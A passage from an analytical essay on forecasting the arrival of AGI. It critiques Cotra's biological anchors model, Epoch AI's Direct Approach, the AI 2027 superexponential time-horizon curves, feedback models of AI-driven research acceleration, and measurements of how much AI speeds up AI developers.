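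He also cited a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec estimated from the retina that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. He extended the trend in computing power and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and that human-level AI would arrive at the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, close to his forecast, but human-level AI did not arrive with them.

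Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute AGI would take at each level of knowledge. Only available compute has a reliable graph. Because knowledge mostly accumulates, the least compute known to be enough for AGI should keep falling. An estimate of the compute AGI will need is therefore more likely to be too high than too low if it is based on today's most efficient method.

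Cotra did allow for this by assuming that better methods halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that a steady reduction can't account for methods nobody has thought of yet. He found the report's rate unbelievable when applied to past systems. By his calculation, it implied that developers could have matched GPT-2 using techniques from before the Transformer and only about twice its compute. It also implied that they could have built a professional-level Go player with the techniques of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program DeepMind built a decade later.

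Later experiments support him on the first example. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Transformers had a 26-fold advantage over LSTMs at about a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-2.

DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla shows another way that brain-based reasoning can mislead. DeepMind found that developers had been training networks that were too large on too little data, and that smaller networks trained on more data gave better results for the same compute. That would normally be a reason to expect AGI sooner. But Cotra's method sets the size of the network by comparison with the brain, and a network of that size now seemed to need more data, so within her framework the finding increased the compute required. One forum commenter objected that a more efficient way to train AI shouldn't make anyone expect AGI later, and the objection seems right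 unless there is an independent reason to think AGI has to be as big as a brain.

Yudkowsky's argument makes a stronger case that the anchors are weak evidence than that they are no evidence. He offered no other way to estimate how much computation AGI would need, and his belief that it would come well before 2050 rested on his own picture of AI research. In a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described that belief as resting on two possibilities, that deep learning would succeed early or that researchers with decades to spare would find something better. So far the first looks more likely, because the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared and performance has mostly kept improving predictably with compute, as Cotra assumed.

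### A limit instead of an estimate

Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, agreed with much of the criticism but still found the report useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he was answering sceptics in general and didn't mention Yudkowsky. He accepted that nobody was likely to build transformative AI the way the report describes, with one enormous training run in which a model learns the hardest tasks by trial and error. He also contrasted the report with climate models, which are meant to include every major influence on temperature, whereas Cotra had left out influences that would almost certainly matter, such as how hard it is to collect suitable training data.

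He thought the report could limit the range of sensible opinions. On its projections, developers in 2060 would be able to afford nearly the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and by 2100 they could afford to repeat the computation of evolution. If compute was the obstacle to AGI, that obstacle would be gone by then, and researchers would have had decades to deal with the others.

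| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two-thirds | one-third to 90% |

The comparison with 20 watts only partly undermines this use of the anchors. To treat evolution as an upper limit, a forecaster need only believe that repeating evolution's work would be more than enough to produce AGI, even if computers and brains use computation differently.

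But an upper limit on the requirement can make a very late date look unlikely only if compute is the main obstacle, and it can't make an early date look unlikely, because someone may find a method that needs less compute. Karnofsky's ceiling of 50% for 2036 depended on other judgements, mainly that 15 years might be too short to solve problems with data and training. That ceiling has aged worse than his other limits. By early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, most of the discussion was about dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and a forecaster who gave more than 50% by 2036 would no longer have stood out.

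### A requirement derived from scaling laws

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, bases its estimate on a measurement of language models rather than on the brain. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the method, which starts from scaling laws. These describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall as developers increase its size and training data. DeepMind had fitted such a law to more than 400 models in its Chinchilla work.

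A model's writing becomes harder to tell from a person's as the model's errors shrink. Epoch AI's researchers imagined an ideal judge that knows exactly how likely each writer is to produce any text. The judge reads, updating the odds after every word, until it is 90% sure whether the writer is a person or an AI. The researchers could use the scaling law to calculate how much text this judge would have to read at any given level of training compute.

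They then assumed that an AI is as good as a person at a task if nobody can tell its work from the person's. They chose the task of writing scientific papers because they expected AI to transform the world by automating science. If readers can't tell by the end of a paper that an AI wrote it, the AI has reached the threshold.

Real readers are worse judges than the ideal one, so the method needs a correction:

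text a human reader needs = slowdown factor × text the ideal judge needs

Suppose a paper has 10,000 words. With a slowdown factor of 10, the AI reaches the threshold when the ideal judge needs 1,000 words to identify it. With a factor of 50, the ideal judge needs only 200 words, so a weaker model that uses less compute is enough. Nobody had measured this factor. Epoch AI's researchers described an experiment that could measure it, but they used their judgement to choose a range for the forecast. They also used judgement to choose a range for the required length of text, since someone could reasonably ask for ten papers instead of one.

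With the model's original ranges, the median date for transformative AI was 2033, with a 10% chance by 2025 and 79% by 2100. Convergence Analysis tried other ranges and found the date fairly sensitive to both guessed inputs. Epoch AI tried to reproduce DeepMind's scaling law and found inconsistencies in the published data, and correcting them made the forecast earlier.

The Direct Approach has an advantage over the anchors because researchers can check a scaling law against each new model, which they can't do with a figure for the computation done by worms. But it extends a curve for ordinary internet text far beyond the models that DeepMind tested. The ability to imitate writing is also an imperfect measure of the ability to do the work described. AI might transform science long before it can imitate a scientist perfectly, which is why Epoch AI called its result an upper bound. On the other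 hand, a judge who only reads a convincing paper can't tell whether the experiment in it took place.

### Six years later

Nobody can yet check Cotra's compute requirement against a result. Her other inputs describe trends, and several years of data on those were available by 2026. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compares her predictions with those from a later forecasting tournament, but the tournament's forecasters didn't estimate the compute requirement.

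Alexander's retrospective relied on John Crox's breakdown of growth rates, which showed that Cotra had been close on both spending and the price of compute. This was impressive, since she wrote before the boom in data centres. She also left out the growing length of training runs, but this was a smaller omission. Her serious error was to assume that algorithmic efficiency would grow about 30% a year, when Crox put the figure at 200%.

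Cotra had told readers not to rely on this input. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, and she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, and measured how much compute each one needed. That amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months.

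Cotra then chose a slower rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but could not measure progress towards a transformative model. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" here and expected some readers to adjust in the other direction.

Her source was a bigger problem than her adjustment. The next table assumes a gap of ten orders of magnitude and 3.6-fold annual growth in training compute, the rate in Crox's comparison.

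| Growth in efficiency | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| 30% a year (Cotra's assumption) | 14.9 |
| 68% a year (halving every 16 months, as in her source) | 12.8 |
| 200% a year (Crox's figure) | 9.7 |

The wrong rate shifted the forecast by about five years, and Cotra's adjustment explains only two of them. The other three came from using image recognition as a guide. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy, so researchers had already made most of the available gains, while the most advanced language models left much more room for improvement. Epoch AI's Direct Approach also took its starting rate from computer vision, but it used a faster rate, about 2.5-fold a year, and then adjusted it.

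Cotra's growth rate for compute was also a little low. With both of her rates, effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year (coincidentally the same as Crox's figure for compute alone), and the ten orders of magnitude take 18 years. Correcting only the efficiency rate reduces that to about 11 years, which supports Alexander's claim that one better input would have brought the forecast close to today's. Crox put the new rates into Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and got AGI in 2030.

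Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The table below starts from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and applies the basic formula to each anchor, without Cotra's limits on how long the trends can last.

| Anchor | Cotra's total growth, 3.6-fold | Crox's total growth, 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
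| Neural network, medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The short-horizon and evolution anchors differ by a factor of a billion, a gap that would take 16 years to cover at Cotra's growth rate and 9 at Crox's. The date implied by the lifetime anchor has passed without AGI, so Cotra was probably right to give that anchor little weight.

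Two critics noticed the weak point before 2026. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model seemed complicated but depended on one or two inputs, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong ones. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster than the report assumed. He also objected that Cotra used single values for trends such as this one, although she used a wide distribution for the compute requirement. She therefore treated the model's least researched input as if it were certain. This helps explain why the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

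### Was the requirement wrong too?

Alexander's account is encouraging for people who build such models because it suggests that Cotra's method was sound and that the forecast's error came from one number, though some of his readers drew a different conclusion.

David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander republished in *Open Thread 422* (2026), questioned how Cotra had judged the efficiency of the machine learning methods of 2020. She first estimated that they were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of her comparisons have nothing to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

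The model reduces the requirement for each year of progress after 2020, so if Cotra's estimate describes the methods of 2010 equally well, the model has left out ten years of progress. At 30% a year, the requirement would be about 1.1 orders of magnitude too high. At 200% a year, it would be 4.8 orders of magnitude too high, a gap that would take between four and five years to close at Crox's rate of growth. Alexander's correction therefore makes the error larger.

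Cotra had some evidence specific to 2020. She compared AI systems with animals whose brains perform a similar amount of computation, and found DeepMind's StarCraft program about as sophisticated as a bee. After weighing everything, she settled on the tenfold allowance in the first step of her derivation. But the comparison with the bee is hard to interpret. Alexander asked "Impressive at what?" in his 2022 response.

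A rebuttal on the forum LessWrong went further and argued that the main error was the estimate of required computation itself. Making that estimate was the hard part of the project, and averaging several estimates helps only if each comes from a method that works. Alexander had defended the average by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a training horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the forecast date. The rebuttal compared this to an economist who predicts 2.5% growth but gives a 10% chance to the second coming and another 10% to the arrival of aliens. Even though those extremes might cancel out, including them would lead a prime minister to question the rest of the forecast.

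That is a good reason for suspicion, but Cotra derived the brain-sized network separately, and it could be roughly right even if the calculation about worms is meaningless. The rebuttal's other, more specific argument is that part of the recent progress in AI came from letting models do more computation while they work on an answer, which a requirement based only on training compute leaves out. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. One commenter replied that the extra computation soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

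Another reader suspected that if Cotra had started with the right rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted other inputs until the date looked reasonable again. Yudkowsky had hinted at the same thing by quoting an old joke that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away, which is where Cotra's median fell. Alexander replied that she had little freedom in choosing the rate, because only one suitable study existed. That is a fair defence of the rate, but it doesn't cover the training horizon or the weights, where she had plenty of freedom. Her 2022 update moved the median by ten years, mainly for reasons other than the rate of algorithmic progress.

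Even after AGI arrives, it may be unclear which input was wrong. Suppose it comes in 2028, from a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the size implied by 3.6-fold annual growth from GPT-3. Cotra stated her requirement in terms of 2020 methods, so checking it means multiplying the training run's compute by eight years of algorithmic progress. The result would be very uncertain, because Ho's 80% interval for the annual rate of that progress runs from 2-fold to 50-fold.

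| Algorithmic progress per year | Requirement with 2020 methods, if AGI arrives in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 3-fold | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 10-fold | 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP |
| 50-fold | 10⁴¹ FLOP |

Cotra's medium-horizon anchor would have been more than a thousand times too high at Crox's threefold rate, and ten times too low at Ho's best guess of tenfold. The calculation about worms would have been exactly right at a fiftyfold rate.

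## What curve should be drawn beyond the data?

A forecaster who has chosen a compute requirement or a time-horizon threshold still has to assume a curve for how AI will reach it. Past data determine only the start of that curve. Many curves fit the data about equally well but reach the same threshold years apart.

titotal illustrated this in June 2025 with six curves based on METR's 80% time horizons, each with a plausible reason for trusting some of the data more than the rest. The table gives the dates at which they reach the two *AI 2027* forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder.

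| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold (six weeks) | Lifland's threshold (ten years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve with Jurkovic's inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the faster pace of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
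| S-curve that levels off at ten hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of the six and chose the ten-hour ceiling arbitrarily. Even at 50% success, public models' horizons had reached only 27 hours by November 2026, so the first two curves have already failed. That still leaves dates from mid-2027 to never. METR has found no slowdown, which counts against a low ceiling, but an S-curve could always bend just beyond the latest measurement.

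### Doublings that get shorter

On *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, each doubling takes a fixed fraction *α* less time than the one before. The write-up described this rule in words, and titotal turned it into a formula. If the first doubling takes *T*₀, the second takes *T*₀(1 − *α*), the third takes *T*₀(1 − *α*)², and so on. The time for *n* doublings is the sum of that series:

*t* = *T*₀ × (1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ) ÷ *α*

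Solving for *n*, and doubling the starting horizon *H*₀ that many times, gives the horizon at time *t*:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × (1 − *αt*/*T*₀)^(ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − *α*))

The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when *α* is 0.10. As *t* approaches *T*₀/*α*, the bracket shrinks to zero and the horizon grows without limit. Neither the starting horizon nor the threshold affects when the horizon becomes infinite.

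The next table uses the forecast's own starting values (a 15-minute horizon and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months) and leaves out any help from AI with research.

| Reduction per doubling | Horizon after a year | Months to one work-month | Months to ten work-years | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 minutes | 42 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 104 minutes | 34 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 115 minutes | 28 | 37 | 45 |
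| 15% | 133 minutes | 24 | 28 | 30 |

After a year, the highest horizon is only 1.4 times the lowest. That difference is well within METR's error bars, so another year of data probably won't be enough to choose between the curves, even though they reach the ten-year threshold almost four years apart.

Fitting the formula to past horizons doesn't settle which curve to use either. In titotal's best fit, the first doubling took 4.6 months and each later one took 8.4% less time than the one before. These values are close to the forecast's, but the horizon became infinite after 55 months instead of 45. The gently accelerating curve in the first table fitted just as well and never becomes infinite.

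The formula stops making sense beyond *T*₀/*α*. When titotal entered the year 2030, the formula returned a number with an imaginary part. A forecaster can still use it as an approximation up to that threshold, but titotal wanted a reason to expect this curve rather than any other accelerating curve.

A Reddit user tested the simulation by changing its starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The most likely date did not move because, under the formula, the roughly 36 added doublings delay the ten-year threshold by only 8 months when each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, they would delay it by more than 13 years.

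The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the first doubling time. Its members think doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so a much weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time. By that rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years. The reply is reasonable, but it means that an error in the measured horizon does affect the forecast. If the true horizon were half the measured one, the first doubling would take 5 months and the curve would reach infinity after 50 months.

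### The argument for an infinite horizon

An AI's time horizon can be infinite, because METR defines a task's length by how long people take to do it. If an AI succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of every length that people can do, its 80% horizon is infinite. METR's researchers made the same point about AGI in their original paper. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, AI time horizons have to rise from hours to infinity along the way, which can't happen through steady doubling.

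Lifland tested this idea by imagining human programmers sped up 100-fold. Suppose an ordinary programmer has a 2% chance of finishing a very long task in the normal time. The fast programmer can make 100 attempts in that time and has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming that the attempts are independent and that the programmer can recognise a success.

Lifland's second argument is that progress should be more sudden on long tasks because the skills they require carry over from one task to another. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. Someone who can already manage a 1,000-year project has presumably learned those skills.

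titotal doubted this. Language models learn from examples, and the internet has far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur might manage a week's programming by following tutorials, but a year-long project needs someone with years of experience.

Some people also object to measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a human. They think of a task's length as something like the number of steps it contains, and on that view there will always be tasks too hard for any given AI. The developers see the appeal of this view but haven't found a precise version of it, and METR's data come from timing people.

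Even if the horizon becomes infinite, that may mean less than it seems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) compares METR's measure to the average time a machine runs between failures. In an invented example, if an AI has a 4% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, and this falls by one percentage point a year, its 50% horizon would start at about 17 hours, rise to 23, 35 and 69 over the next three years, and become infinite in the fourth. The error rate falls steadily throughout, and the AI ends up perfectly reliable at one kind of task. It could still lack creativity, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

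The argument also doesn't settle when the acceleration would begin, since a horizon that must eventually become infinite could keep doubling steadily for years first. Lifland accepts that this is conceivable but expects the acceleration to show earlier. He and his colleagues hadn't spent much time comparing formulas before they published, so they used a simple one.

When Lifland later estimated how hard various jumps would be, no single value of *α* matched his answers. Comparing jumps of hours with jumps of weeks implied a reduction of about 7% per doubling, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after 64 months at 7% and after 15 months at 30%. He set the median for the December 2025 model at 8%, partly because 30% fitted past data badly. That model applies the reduction to the effective compute each doubling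 needs, rather than to the months it takes.

### Feedback from AI research

AI's help with research is another possible reason for acceleration, and the subject of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). A common way to model this is to let the growth of AI software's efficiency, *A*, depend on its present level:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^(1 + *ε*)

Here *k* is the initial growth rate and *ε* is the strength of the feedback. If *A* starts at 1, the solution is:

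*A*(*t*) = (1 − *εkt*)^(−1/*ε*)

When *ε* is positive, growth becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(*εk*). When *ε* is zero, growth is exponential, and when *ε* is negative, growth slows. The table uses an invented *k* of 0.5 a year.

| *ε* | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.63 | 2.59 | 4.05 | never |
| 0 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | never |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 2.87 | 5.08 | 20 years |
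| 0.5 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 16.0 | 4 years |

This equation also produces the *AI 2027* curve, since shortening each doubling by 10% is the same as setting *ε* to about 0.15. The forecast added AI's help with research separately. As titotal pointed out, this made even the runs labelled "exponential" accelerate.

In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind, with *ε* equal to 1, to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed and the population is still finite, because its growth rate began to fall within about a decade of the forecast.

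The value of *ε* depends on the returns to research effort. Economists often write progress as *E*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*), where *E* is research effort. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as it did in the AI Futures Model. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *E* is proportional to the AI's efficiency, *A*, so *ε* = *λ* − *β*. Software progress then accelerates if *λ*/*β* is above 1.

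Ord attributes this use of the equation to a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues. In 2025, Davidson and Houlden worked on a version in which AI does a growing share of the research labour as it becomes more efficient. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson and Houlden mainly used past trends in how efficiently AI reaches a given level of performance to judge whether progress would accelerate. The AI Futures developers instead used estimates of research taste.

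Estimates of the ratio fall on both sides of 1. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use central values of 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β* from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* These values give a ratio of 1.39 and an *ε* of 0.39. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, efficiency becomes infinite after 19 months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI that covers labour and experimental compute together. If compute is fixed and labour has the two-thirds weight they cite, the ratio falls to about 0.64 and software progress slows.

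*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general test that doesn't require fixed exponents. Each link in a feedback loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities in a loop gives its strength, and adding the strengths of all the loops gives the total. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips.

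Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% more efficient software raises AI's capability by 0.9%, and each 1% of capability speeds up research by 1.4%. The loop's strength is 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26. Suppose also that, for a given capability, existing discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones, so there is no second loop to add. Progress then accelerates. If a shortage of computing power for experiments halves the 1.4% to 0.7%, the loop's strength falls to 0.63 and progress slows.

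Cunningham and colleagues expect links to change in this way. Human labour, data and several uses of compute could each become a bottleneck, so progress might accelerate for a while and then slow. They roughly estimate that feedback is too weak today for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The feedback equation raises *A* to a fixed power, so any faster-than-exponential growth in it reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. If *A* instead grows at a rate proportional to *A* × log *A*, it outpaces every exponential but remains finite at every date. The same is true of an AI whose monthly growth rate rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on.

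Real improvements also take time, because developers have to design, train and deploy each system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. Growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if AI goes through infinitely many cycles before then, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Li and colleagues found the same in a version of their model with a delay before each improvement takes effect, where any fixed delay, however short, prevents infinite growth.

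A thought experiment by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff shows the effect. Suppose AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they achieve the next doubling in one year and the one after in six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, computers are only 32 times faster after four years, and their speed then grows 16-fold a year.

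Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely. He suggests that growth might accelerate from a human pace to a machine pace, continue exponentially at that pace, and then level off as the technology approaches its limits. If so, forecasts would be least reliable when they extend the curve from its most explosive part.

However, removing the infinity may change the forecast date of AGI very little. In the *AI 2027* curve where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, suppose no doubling can take less than six weeks. The horizon then never becomes infinite, but it takes only 39 months instead of 37 to reach ten years. Showing that infinite growth is impossible therefore doesn't show that the forecast is much too early.

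### Progress that arrives by chance

A smooth curve gives a single date even though nobody can know when the next good idea will come. Li and colleagues replaced the smooth growth in the feedback equation with separate improvements that arrive at random times, more often as AI gets better. The date of infinite growth then becomes a probability distribution. If each improvement doubles efficiency, their formulas put the average wait for infinite growth at 19 months, with a standard deviation of 7 months, even when the forecaster knows every input exactly. The uncertainty doesn't shrink relative to the time left as the date approaches. When the expected wait is down to 5 months, the standard deviation is still almost 2 months.

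They also calculated how soon an observer could tell acceleration from steady growth. Suppose each improvement adds 1% to efficiency and *ε* is 0.39. Suppose also that the observer sees every improvement and knows both the initial rate and how fast it would rise if growth was accelerating. The observer would then need about 130 improvements to tell the two apart at a 5% error level, and by then nearly 40% of the expected wait would be over. Outsiders see only occasional model releases, so they would probably need longer.

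Uncertainty about *ε* can make the average wait infinite, even if growth explodes eventually in every case. Suppose a forecaster considers every value from 0 to 0.5 equally likely, with *k* at 0.5 a year. The median wait is 8 years, but the wait has a 10% chance of exceeding 40 years and a 1% chance of exceeding 400. The forecaster can report this median, but not a meaningful average, because the average is infinite.

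### A model with eight inputs

The AI Futures developers simulate progress in small steps because AI's help with research, easier doublings and slower growth in chips or staff can occur together and affect one another. Thomas Kwa's model for METR keeps these interactions but has 8 parameters instead of 33. Kwa distrusted the AI Futures Model's sensitivity to the shape of the time-horizon curve, so he left time horizons out. His model tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, *f*, which follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. As in Davidson's model, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, which multiplies their labour on each by 1/(1 − *f*).

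At 99% automation, labour on the remaining tasks increases a hundredfold. Research speeds up by much less because it also depends on compute. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, the hundredfold increase multiplies research output by only about 2.6.

The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. Kwa deliberately made several conservative assumptions. AI never automates every task, it can't substitute for people on the tasks that remain, and the model has no separate measure of research taste. Even so, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035 in most simulations.

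Kwa's inputs are "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and from asking people. The two that matter most are how much effective compute it takes to automate more work and how quickly ideas get harder to find. His range for the first implies that going from automating half of tasks to 99% takes between 3 and 8.4 orders of magnitude more effective compute. At the growth rates he assumed for January 2026, 5-fold a year for software and 2.6-fold for compute, that would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years without any feedback.

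Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. But he had spent only about 15 hours on his model and had tried only variations on one basic design. He also thought the model probably couldn't be tested on past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025. His small model is easier to question than the full one, but it is based on no better evidence about future automation.

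### When compute growth slows

Most of the curves so far bend upwards. Whitfill and colleagues asked how a slowdown in compute growth would affect time horizons. They assumed that a model's horizon depends on its effective compute and that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. If training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, a slowdown reduces horizon growth through both smaller training runs and slower algorithmic progress.

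Between 2019 and 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates. On these assumptions, the relationship between them must then have been constant too, which gives a simple rule:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

Halving the growth of compute therefore doubles the horizon's doubling time. For example, at November's pace of 3.6 months per doubling, the 50% horizon would go from 27 hours to a work-year in about 22 months. If compute growth halved after the first 12 months, it would take almost 33 months.

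To check the rule, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share training methods, so differences in compute explain most of the differences in performance. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. The line flattened somewhat at the top, even after the researchers adjusted for how developers had trained the largest models.

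They then applied the rule to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. This moved the forecast for the one-month 50% horizon from 2029 to 2033 and delayed the one-month 80% horizon by seven years compared with the simple trend. More distant thresholds are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. When the researchers allowed for the flattening, even the one-week 50% horizon was delayed by seven years instead of two.

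These delays depend on the assumption that only compute limits algorithmic progress, which excludes the possibility of an explosion driven by AI labour. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly. When Whitfill and colleagues did this, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding large amounts of AI labour could change the result much more.

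Events since the paper also count against strict proportionality. The doubling time for METR's time horizon has fallen from about seven months to 3.6, so if the rule held, compute growth should have nearly doubled. Epoch AI's figures show no such increase. Developers may have found better uses for their compute, such as reinforcement learning, or AI may already be speeding up their work. The rule is still a useful warning that a trend can depend on growing inputs, but the delays of several years that it predicts now look too precise.

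### When a formula gives the date

A forecaster can use a formula instead of a simulation when the growth rate depends only on how capable AI is, only on the date, or on the product of one factor for each. Steady doubling, the *AI 2027* curve, the feedback equation and the rule for slower compute all meet this condition. The forecaster can then write the forecast date as a single expression, though calculating the final sum sometimes requires a computer.

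Growth in the feedback equation can still become infinite if changing inputs make *k* vary over time. This happens when *k*, added up over the years, reaches 1/*ε*, which is 2 when *ε* is 0.5. If *k* stays at 0.5 a year, the total reaches 2 in 4 years. If *k* starts at 0.5 and falls by 20% a year because chips and staff grow more slowly, it takes 10 years. If *k* falls by 25% a year, the total never reaches 2, and efficiency levels off at about 58 times its starting value.

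The condition fails when the effects of capability and outside inputs on growth can't be separated. Even Kwa's small model fails it, because the share of automated tasks depends on both compute and software, and in turn changes how fast software improves. A similar problem arises when better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. In such cases, a forecaster usually has to simulate the process step by step or leave something out.

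A formula doesn't determine which curve is right, so the forecaster has to choose. In the last example, the forecast changes from 10 years to never if *k* falls by 25% a year instead of 20%. In the *AI 2027* formula, it changes from 30 months to 90 if each doubling gets 5% shorter instead of 15%. A simulation still requires that choice, but it lets the forecaster see how other parts of the process might change the result.

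## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The curves that bend upwards do so mostly because AI helps to improve AI, so a forecaster has to decide how much it helps today. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project was still choosing between a developer experiment, a staff survey and one researcher's private estimate. In November, METR published an estimate for a whole company, and five days later the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward.

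### Measuring one person's uplift

METR ran a randomised experiment from February to June 2025 in which experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI and some without. AI slowed them down by about 20%. In an analysis of uplift at Anthropic, Kwa (2026) recalls that the developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. It measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR doesn't trust the result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If AI made half of all developers 10% faster and tripled the speed of the other half, but the second half refused to take part, the experiment would measure a gain of only 10%. METR had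 also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound.

A survey can include people who refuse to work without AI, but it only collects their opinions. Anthropic's staff have reported steadily larger gains. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the forum user wunan cites a median of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users. The Decoder reports that 130 employees gave a median of 4x for Mythos Preview in March 2026. The survey that the AI Futures Project used, published in April, had a geometric mean of 4x, which a few very high answers affect less than they would an ordinary average.

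Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, because METR's research shows that developers overestimate their gains. Developers in METR's first experiment overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, a reported 4x would be about 2.7x, though nobody knows whether the two groups are equally biased. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey. It recommended a larger sample, different framing and finer answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a "no".

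Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7 for all AI research labour, not just coding. Lifland and colleagues expected his figure for coding alone to be higher. Greenblatt doesn't work at Anthropic, so he has less reason to overrate its models, but he hadn't published the estimate and readers can't examine how he reached it.

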